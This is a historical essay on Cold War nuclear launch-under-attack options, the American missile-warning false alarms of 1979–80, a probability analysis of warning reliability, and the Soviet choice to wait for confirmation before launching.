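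The team did not want a president to launch the ICBMs under attack, but it recommended a separate option to limit the damage if one did. There was no plan for launching the ICBMs alone under attack. A president who wanted to save them would have had to fire them at their existing targets, and the team expected this to kill so many civilians that the Soviet Union would probably strike American cities in return. An option aimed at military targets away from cities would be less likely to provoke such a strike.

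Brown ordered work on the option to begin. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978), a set of draft orders from December, describes it as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and not a replacement for making the missiles less vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs were to prepare several versions so that officials could compare the damage each would do with the number of people it would kill. According to the National Security Archive, the option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982, and only once it fitted into a wider redesign of the war plan.

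### Entry into the war plan

A launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles took effect earlier, on 1 October 1979, in a new edition of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the main American nuclear war plan. Declassified records do not show why it came so soon or whether the instructions required proof of a nuclear explosion before launch.

Odom criticized the option within days. On 3 October a West Coast radar had wrongly reported a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon, and the Pentagon had woken him at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the call and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that staff could have connected him and Carter at once, but that nobody could have made a confident decision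 from the data available.

Odom gave his full critique on 8 October in the White House's *Launch From Under Attack* (1979), a one-page memorandum. Its title refers to the American option, not the later Soviet posture. He thought the warning system was too poor to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that the Soviet Union was highly likely to attack and disable the system. The option was aimed at "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets", and he could not see what it would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response".

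He also identified a technical problem that planners call fratricide. If the president used the option and ordered one of the large attacks a few minutes later, blast and radiation from the first wave would destroy many of the warheads in the second, so a hurried first decision could undermine a more considered one. Finally, Odom feared a leak. The government said its policy was to control escalation, and news of the option would look like an admission that the United States had fallen behind.

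The point about empty silos is a little overstated. A Soviet attack need not have used every missile, and some officials in 1978 wanted to keep aiming at silos in case the Soviet Union reloaded them. But the targets plainly differed from those Sloss's team had recommended, which fits Odom's complaint about the lack of a rationale. Odom asked Brzezinski to have Brown withdraw the option. The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

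Strategic Air Command then persuaded Brown that Minutemen alone could not meet the war plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option. The 1978 review had proposed the option as a smaller and less provocative choice, but it became one of the plan's major attacks.

### Three and a half minutes

In mid-1981 the new Reagan administration had the Joint Chiefs test whether the option would work. Their study covered a surprise attack and an attack on American forces already on high alert, and found poor prospects in both. In the high-alert case, only 3.5 minutes passed between the first Soviet submarine missile leaving the water and the first attacks on American command and communications systems. In that time, officers had to assess the warning, the president had to decide, and the command centre had to send the order. The study found that "no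 combination of systems and procedure was fast enough". It rated the command system's chance of reliably carrying out the option as "extremely low".

McDonnell Douglas's estimates for the separate steps, and Knight-Boyle's faster figure for sending the order, show how far short it fell.

| Step | Using McDonnell Douglas's figures | Using Knight-Boyle's figure for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the command centre | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
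| Command centre sends the order | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Left to assess the attack, find the president and decide | None (2.5 minutes short) | 0.5 minutes |

Even with the faster figure, the president would have had less than half a minute after someone reached him. The silos might still have been intact then, because Soviet submarine missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy them and the ICBMs would have been many minutes away. The Minutemen would have been ready to fire but would have had no dependable way to receive the order. The option was meant to answer a different danger, and a faster missile or launch crew would not have helped.

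According to Burr (2012), in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, the Joint Chiefs found that bombers, submarines and ICBMs all had low odds of being able to launch under attack if the Soviet Union used its first warheads against communications. He also raises the possibility that American studies exaggerated the threat. Soviet submarines in the Atlantic were exposed to American anti-submarine forces, and little is known about Soviet targeting. The 3.5 minutes is best read as a worst case, because it is based on a submarine already being in position and able to fire without interference. Warning was also improving, with satellites detecting about 60 per cent of missile launches in 1978 and 96 per cent in 1980.

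The Joint Chiefs asked for better command systems so that leaders could respond quickly to warning. Reagan made this his highest strategic priority, though he did not say so publicly, and requested more than $14 billion for it in his 1983 budget. Some of the money was for making a quick launch possible, and the rest was for helping leaders and communications survive longer, which would have made a quick launch less necessary.

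### A capability without a declared policy

Although the studies disagreed about the option's value, presidents and their advisers agreed to tell Moscow as little as possible about it. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Kissinger, by then President Ford's secretary of state, argued that Soviet leaders would find an attack on the silos very hard to contemplate because the Minutemen alone, launched on warning, could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Iklé, then head of the arms control agency, objected that such a posture was "accident prone". Kissinger replied that the government could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. He and the Pentagon's leaders wanted the Soviet Union to remain unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we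 appear irrational".

Carter kept to this line in Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980, his main order on nuclear strategy. It stated that launch on warning was not American policy but required "pre-planned options" for launching vulnerable ICBMs on warning. Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, which replaced it in 1981, was more guarded. The United States was not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. The directive ordered the forces to be ready to launch bombers on warning, since crews could be called back, and left the launch-under-attack option in the war plan.

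Ambiguity had a sound military purpose. A declared policy of launching would have limited the president's choices and provoked the fears that Nitze described, but if the United States had declared that it would wait, Soviet planners would have concluded that they could safely attack the silos. Gerard Smith had recognized the danger of ambiguity in 1970, when he worried that a Soviet government that expected the worst might act on that expectation.

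Secrecy protected the option from public argument in the United States as well as from Soviet planners. Builder and his colleagues advised against announcing the capability because opponents would attack it as dangerous. When the Air Force wanted to demonstrate it by firing a Minuteman from California on a signal from a warning satellite, a supporter of the idea admitted that the test might "revive emotional responses in Congress". Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth cancelled it. The risk of error did not depend on whether anyone had declared a policy, because crews trained for a quick launch and missiles stood ready regardless. Later presidents who criticised the posture left it in place.

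### Minutes and a prepared menu

American presidents kept the decision to launch throughout. Nobody in these records proposed that a computer should launch the Minutemen, and Kissinger told Iklé that a president would always have to give the order. It is harder to establish whether a president in this position would have been deliberating. Deliberation requires time to weigh reasons, some grasp of what each choice would do, and the freedom to ask for other choices.

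The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, a military office in Nebraska, drew up the options. According to Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, civilians did not properly examine the staff's work, and the staff disregarded some of the guidance that Carter and Reagan had issued. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s. A president could therefore have picked an option mistakenly believing that it did what he had asked for. The launch-under-attack option that Odom read suggests that this could happen, because its targets were so different from those in the review.

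One defence of the arrangement is that a president could deliberate before an attack. He could study the options in peacetime, question the planners, and settle in advance what he would do, so that in the crisis he would only have to recognise which situation he was in. Murray's analysts in effect said that this would require a president and successors who knew the warning systems thoroughly. Carter, a former naval officer who took more interest in the details than most presidents, still did not know about some of the satellites' weaknesses after a year in office.

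Preparation also cannot settle whether a particular warning is true, which is the most important question on the night. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department found that a president might not be able to be sure an attack was under way until nuclear weapons had exploded. Satellites later improved the evidence, but the president would still have had to judge it quickly. He could have prevented a launch by refusing to approve it, but he would have had little basis for approving one except the confidence of the officers briefing him.

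Refusing to launch on warning required much less information than launching. A president who had decided in peacetime never to fire on warning, as McNamara reportedly had, would not have had to assess the sensor data before the first warhead landed.

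## American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

Two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, a radar in Oregon falsely reported a Soviet missile. Over the next eight months the American warning system produced at least four more false alarms, each showing hundreds or thousands of incoming missiles. Officers rejected all of them within minutes, and no president had to make a decision. Defense Secretary Harold Brown concluded that human judgement had corrected the computers and would do so again. His critics doubted that human judgement would work as well in a crisis.

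### How officers checked a warning

Warnings went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described how officers there assessed a suspicious report. The duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the forces could take first steps to protect themselves. A missile attack conference, which had never been held, would have added the president.

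Display conferences were common because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to natural sources of heat. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 more about possible threats to North America. They held another 69 about possible threats in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those eighteen months escalated to a threat assessment conference.

The main protection against error was to detect an attack in two different ways, which engineers called dual phenomenology. A natural heat source might fool a satellite's infrared sensor, but a radar would have nothing to track. A radar might mistake another object for a missile. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radar in Greenland did this with the moon in 1960, but the moon has no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect.

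The satellites and the newest coastal radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

### A missile off Oregon

The alarm that woke Odom on 3 October 1979 came from the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast. He wrote that day that the radar had reported a launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact about 150 nautical miles off the coast. Strictly, the duty officer in the Pentagon should then have called a conference code-named NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Zbigniew Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had picked up a missile and the predicted time of impact was passing.

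Two days later, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that nobody had found an explanation. Investigators had suspected a Soviet object falling out of orbit, but this now seemed less likely, and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to such an object, a rocket body close to re-entry. The cross-check worked only because an officer chose to wait when procedure required him to raise the alarm.

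Real launches could be ambiguous too. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, explained that one missile's "fan" of possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to trigger another threat assessment conference.

### 9 November 1979

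The alarm of 9 November began while NORAD was testing software on its new missile-warning computers, the 427M system. The software simulated a Soviet attack, and for about three minutes the simulated data reached the operational side of the system, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The warning screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, and the false attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon as well as at NORAD. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, it resembled an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

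In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received data directly from some of the sensors, noticed contradictions. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's own assessment.

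By then aircraft were taking off. NORAD launched ten interceptors, and the president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. Accounts differ on whether the alert went further. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's account deserves more weight because, although he had reason to be reassuring, he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the operational reports.

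The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running on NORAD's computers and somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

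Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not heard of the warning at the time. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had reason to worry. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In its reply, Washington called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

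### The stray 2s of 1980

The alarms of the following spring came from errors in a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a small computer that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles on 28 May. They disappeared after six seconds, and nobody acted.

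The fault came back on 3 June and lasted half an hour. Brown's memorandum and the Senate investigation together give the sequence.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
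| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 submarine missiles, and soon 220 ICBMs, all of them marked as having already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

When SAC telephoned NORAD, NORAD's staff had no sign of a launch. Their own screens received data by another route, and they could not see what NORAD's computers were sending to the other posts. Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

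The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But standing procedures also required precautions once such a conference was called. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD's engineers then tried to reproduce the fault by running the system exactly as it had been on 3 June. They succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. A program installed to catch a repetition failed. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines again. SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, and NORAD switched to a backup computer.

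Investigators traced the 2s to a 46-cent integrated circuit but were not completely sure. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater list a later engineering analysis that attributed the fault to the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins, so the chip is the probable cause.

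The repairs went beyond the chip. NORAD replaced the test message with one that contained no missile counts, added error checks, and gave its staff a display of everything they were sending. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the crews on any sign of an attack. Under the new procedure, they usually had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first. These changes removed particular faults, but in 1985 the GAO found that false events had not stopped.

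### The three o'clock call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months comes from *From the Shadows*, the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff who later directed the CIA. Brzezinski told Gates that Odom woke him at three in the morning to say the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems showed no Soviet launches. Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

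In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, as did others, including IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), an early version of Kimball's essay. In March 2020 the National Security Archive published more documents, and Kimball revised his text to date the call to 3 June 1980. He still gave the test software as the cause of the call, although that software caused the November alarm, not the June one.

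The June date fits several details of the story. The false data appeared shortly before 2:30 a.m., SAC's crews did start their engines, and 2,200 is close to the 2,020 on SAC's screen. Burr also connects 2,200 with a 1980 alarm. Odom was awake and listening to the conference of 3 June. His note on it, quoted in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting, reads, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

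But the rest of the story is hard to match with that night. NORAD never reported an attack in June, and Odom was listening to a conference whose members already believed the data were false. *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski's memorandum to Carter shortly afterwards, answers two questions about the computers but does not mention that anyone had woken him or that he had nearly called the president. He may have had reasons to leave that out. A night call in June 1980 remains possible, but the details in the memoir cannot all come from one event. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined Odom's own call at four in the morning in October, the test software from November and the numbers from June.

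### Faults that all the sensors shared

The strongest claim for cross-checking came from a 1971 McDonnell Douglas study. As quoted by the National Security Archive, the company called the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible", and the chance that two systems measuring different phenomena would give matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal".

The first part of the claim was already doubtful. Lawrence Lynn, the analyst who prepared Kissinger's 1969 briefing against launch on warning, had estimated that half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon radar, which watched for disturbances in radio signals, were false. He expected that the new warning satellite "may produce one false alarm per year". The second part holds up better, because two sensors did not wrongly agree in any of the 1979 and 1980 alarms.

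The company had calculated the wrong risk, however, because the alarms of November and June started in the computers and message links that handled the sensors' data, not in the sensors. The GAO described the communications segment of the 427M system, which connected NORAD to all its sensors and to the other command posts, as its "single most critical element". A fault there can produce false data that appears to come from several sensors at once. On 3 June one small computer sent SAC false warnings of both a submarine attack and an ICBM attack that seemed to come from the northern radars. To an officer with no other source of data, this would have looked like agreement between separate sensors.

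SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines from the satellites and the coastal radars, but these gave incomplete protection because the northern radars, which were supposed to confirm an ICBM attack, reported only through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater also learned that hardware or software failures caused NORAD's computers and communications to send out false information perhaps two or three times a year.

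### The chance that an alarm is real

Even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong the effect is. Write A for an attack beginning in a given ten-minute period and W for a warning in that period. Then

P(A given W) = P(W given A) × P(A) / [P(W given A) × P(A) + P(W given no A) × P(no A)]

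Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Nobody knows the true figure, so this one is only an illustration. Suppose also that the satellite never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year, as Lynn estimated. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so the chance of an attack in any one period, P(A), is 0.001/52,560, and the chance of a false alarm is 1/52,560. The number of periods cancels out, so the chance that an alarm is real is 0.001/(0.001 + 1), or about one in a thousand.

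If a second sensor were just as good and failed for entirely separate reasons, both would give false alarms in the same ten minutes only about once in 52,560 years. The chance that a double alarm is real would then be 0.001/(0.001 + 0.000019), or about 98 per cent.

This result depends on the two sensors being independent. Suppose a computer that handles data from both produces a false double alarm once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent. The second sensor has made the evidence only ten times better, whereas an independent one would have made it about 50,000 times better.

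| Evidence | False alarms a year | Chance it is real, if attacks have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance it is real, if 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 0.00002 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Two sensors sharing a computer that fails once in ten years | 0.1 | 1% | 9% |

The assumption of one failure in ten years is generous, since the system sent out false warnings of attack on four separate days between November 1979 and June 1980. The calculation also simplifies the real judgement by treating a warning as a yes or no, when officers could consider the details of the reported attack. For example, a single missile heading for the open sea would be an unlikely start to a nuclear war.

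### Brown's human safeguards

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, gave Carter his fullest defence on 13 June. He argued that missiles flew so fast that part of the warning system had to be automatic, and that the automatic part would sometimes mislead. The Defense Department had therefore made people an essential part of the system, and Brown was confident that they would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. He saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. He added that starting bomber engines was a mild precaution compared with SAC's practice in the 1950s and 1960s of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

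Brown had been less calm in private a week earlier. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June he called the situation "very serious" and said that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" and to make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

Outside reviewers reached different conclusions. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the country been close to nuclear war in June, while GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because the senators were describing the launch of weapons and the GAO officials were describing how the forces behaved, and the forces did react to false data.

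The officers checked whether the warnings made sense, while the computers passed on whatever numbers they received. Nobody had programmed the system to notice that it was absurd for 220 missiles to have landed without an explosion. People also telephoned one another, and in the Oregon case an officer waited until the predicted time of impact had passed. (A Soviet officer applied a similar test of plausibility to an alarm in 1983.) The second June incident is the clearest comparison, because the program written to catch the error missed it and the staff caught it within minutes.

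The officers' judgement still depended on good evidence from machines. Brown gave the "redundancy" of the warning paths part of the credit for the handling of the November false alarm. Without the direct sensor lines, the officers would have had far less reason to doubt the display and might have trusted it too much, a tendency researchers have since tested in experiments.

### Sagan and Blair

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputed Brown's optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen in systems so complex that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and avoided harder questions about the command system's design. They learned little from each failure because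 they had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

Events between the two alarms support him. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported that he did not know whether human or computer error had caused the November alarm, but that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Those safeguards covered testing, but the next failure, less than three months later, came from the message links. The GAO found that eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared development of the computers, and that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard model too weak for the work. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom likewise advised Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to investigate themselves.

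Sagan's argument on this point can be taken too far. NORAD did correct some things. It launched no interceptors in June, and its test centre was working by September. New faults kept appearing, as his theory predicts, but they would also be expected in any large computer system that engineers are still building. No false alarm led to an irreversible step.

Bruce Blair argued that the war plan's launch-under-attack option weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already landed. Brown's officers needed up to six minutes in November 1979, and longer in June 1980, to determine formally whether the alarm was real. A president who means to launch before impact has to make the decision during some of those same minutes. Blair also wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alerts.

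### Why calm periods prove little

All these alarms came when Washington had no particular reason to expect an attack. Sagan argued that they might have gone worse during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 show how easily a test could have coincided with an alarm. If Soviet crews had fired in the early hours of 3 June, satellites would have detected real missiles while SAC's screen was showing false ones.

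An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 in 100. The satellite still gives one false alarm a year, or about 0.02 a week, so the chance that a single alarm is real is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or about one in three, compared with one in a thousand in a calm year. The officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were right to be sceptical, but the same scepticism would be much harder to justify in a crisis, even if the alarm were false.

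In a war, a lack of warnings from the sensors would also be less reassuring. It reassured officers in November 1979 because they knew that the satellites and radars were working. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, so a radar that sent no warning might have been destroyed.

The record is also too short to show that errors are very rare. Officers handled 147 possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980 without a disastrous mistake. If their chance of making such a mistake had been one in fifty each time, they would still have had about a one in twenty chance of making none.

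False alarms could also weaken the response to a real attack. After the June data proved false, Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" in the command posts, and they asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a stray signal. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

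## The Soviet choice to wait for confirmation

The American officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had up to half an hour before the reported missiles would have landed. Soviet officers would usually have had less time. Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet Union responded by planning not to launch on warning. Its leaders could make their missiles ready to receive a launch order, but they expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving one.

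The evidence that the Soviet Union chose to wait for confirmation is thin. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, found almost no documents about Soviet accidents and relied on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. His account of the command procedure draws heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped design the system. Bruce Blair, who also talked to Russian officers, concluded that the Soviet Union had followed the United States into launch on warning.

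### The "small civil war"

For most of the 1960s Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would use their long-range missiles in a war. According to Podvig, they counted on having time to raise readiness during a crisis. A separate directorate of the Defence Ministry stored the warheads for the first ICBMs apart from the missiles, and Soviet bombers never patrolled with nuclear weapons. In the second half of the decade the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with warheads already fitted.

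By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light missiles and 200 heavy ones, many of them in silos that gave little protection. Podvig writes in *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) that the military's main option was probably to strike first. Such a strike would have aimed to get enough warheads to American territory before an American attack destroyed the missiles, though it could not have disarmed the United States.

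A dispute over the next generation of missiles, which became known as the "small civil war", forced a choice. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to continue deploying simple missiles in large numbers and to keep the option of firing first. He thought any change would be too complex and expensive. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the missile industry's main research institute, and Leonid Smirnov, who ran the government's Military-Industrial Commission, thought it unreasonable to rely on missiles that an enemy could easily destroy. They wanted hardened silos and a strategy of retaliation, and they had the support of Dmitry Ustinov, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

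The leadership gave the question to a commission of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh. After more than a year, the commission recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with the weapons that survived. The Defence Council, a small group of senior political and military leaders, approved this in July 1969, and the military reluctantly accepted it.

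The outcome fits John Hines's finding that arms industry managers had more influence than the General Staff over which weapons the country built. His 1995 thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, is based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials.

Podvig's accounts differ on whether the commission considered launch on warning. In 2021 he wrote that it did not, and in 2025 that planners considered the idea and rejected it. Either way, the Soviet Union could not have launched on warning in 1969, because its first two early-warning radars, near Murmansk and Riga, became operational in August 1970 (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Podvig's account of the 1970s is stronger evidence that waiting was a choice, since it has the Soviet Union keeping to ride-out throughout the decade, even after it had working sensors.

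### A force that expected heavy losses

A country that plans to ride out an attack must assume it will lose most of its silo-based missiles. Podvig uses this to explain why the Soviet Union put several warheads on each of its new missiles, which American analysts saw as preparation for a first strike. If ten of 200 heavy missiles survived, they could hit ten targets with one warhead each, or a hundred with ten warheads each.

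The Soviet target list was also fairly short. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that the surviving launchers could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who thought in these terms had much less reason than the Americans to save every missile.

Podvig rejects the idea that vulnerable silos pressured Soviet leaders to "use or lose" their missiles, because their plans already assumed that most would be lost. He estimates that Soviet missiles could have destroyed at most about 20 per cent of the Minuteman silos in the 1970s, and perhaps over half in the 1980s. McDonnell Douglas had put the worst case at 85 per cent by 1976. If Podvig is right, the United States adopted its launch-under-attack option to deal with a threat that was still some way off.

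Hardening silos to ride out an attack was expensive, so 580 of about 1,400 Soviet silos were still the soft ones built in the 1960s. Planners accepted this partly because their many missiles gave them some margin, and partly because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough for a disarming strike.

### How much warning Moscow could expect

The Soviet Union had less warning than the United States because of geography. The American radars in Greenland, Alaska and England were far forward of the American missile fields. Soviet radars were much closer to the targets they protected, so they detected incoming missiles later. American submarines could also fire from positions near Soviet territory.

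*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) compares the two countries' warning times, using the forces and sensors of that period. In most cases the United States would have had confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have had no warning from any sensor until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from a second kind of sensor might have come only 15 to 17 minutes before, or ten in some cases.

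By the shorter American estimates, Minuteman missiles needed six or seven minutes after the president's decision to get safely clear. If Soviet missiles had needed the same time, a confirmation ten minutes before impact would have left the leaders three or four minutes to meet and decide. Satellites did not give Soviet leaders much more time, because their radars would still have confirmed an attack late.

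The comparison applies best to attacks on missile silos. Soviet submarines in the Cold War patrolled much closer to the American coast than Russian ones did in 2006, and the Joint Chiefs' 1981 study estimated that Washington would have only 3.5 minutes in the worst case. If Washington was the first target, an American president could have as little time as a Soviet general secretary.

Soviet officers also distrusted their sensors. Satellites and radars misread natural phenomena, and computers and communication lines often failed. In 2006 Podvig argued that this distrust was a safeguard, because operators who expected errors would question an alarm. He thought a credible false alarm was less likely in the United States but might be more likely to lead to a launch there, because American operators had a better system and more confidence in it. American officers did question the alarms of 1979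 and 1980, but they could compare them with direct data from the sensors.

### From alarm to launch order

In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes a sequence of steps that would have enabled them to do so after a report of an attack.

The early-warning system produced an alarm and graded it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces then assessed the alarm and reported to the General Staff, the military's central headquarters. Some alarms, probably including those for a massive launch, went up the chain automatically, and the assessments followed. Ryabikhin writes that an operator could not stop an automatic warning but could use a separate channel to argue that it was an error.

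After the General Staff's command centre validated the alarm, its duty officer called the country's leaders over Kavkaz, a secure network. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command from portable Cheget terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". In Russia today, according to Ryabikhin, permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three terminals.

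The preliminary command connected the system so that a launch order could travel to the missiles over several channels, but it did not order a launch. The General Staff then waited for positive confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Military-Industrial Commission, told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident.

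The American and Soviet procedures therefore asked their leaders to decide different things during the flight of the missiles.

| | American launch under attack | Soviet procedure, as Podvig describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before the first impact | Whether to launch, and at which targets | Whether to send the preliminary command |
| Evidence available for that decision | Sensor reports | Sensor reports |
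| Result if the alarm is false | Missiles are in flight and nobody can recall them | Missiles can receive a launch order, but nobody has sent one |
| Decision after the first explosions | What to do with the remaining forces | Whether to launch at all |

This division let Soviet leaders send the preliminary command on doubtful evidence, because a mistake would not start a war. But the command removed a physical barrier to launching, and if American intelligence had noticed the change during a crisis, it might have taken it for preparation for an attack.

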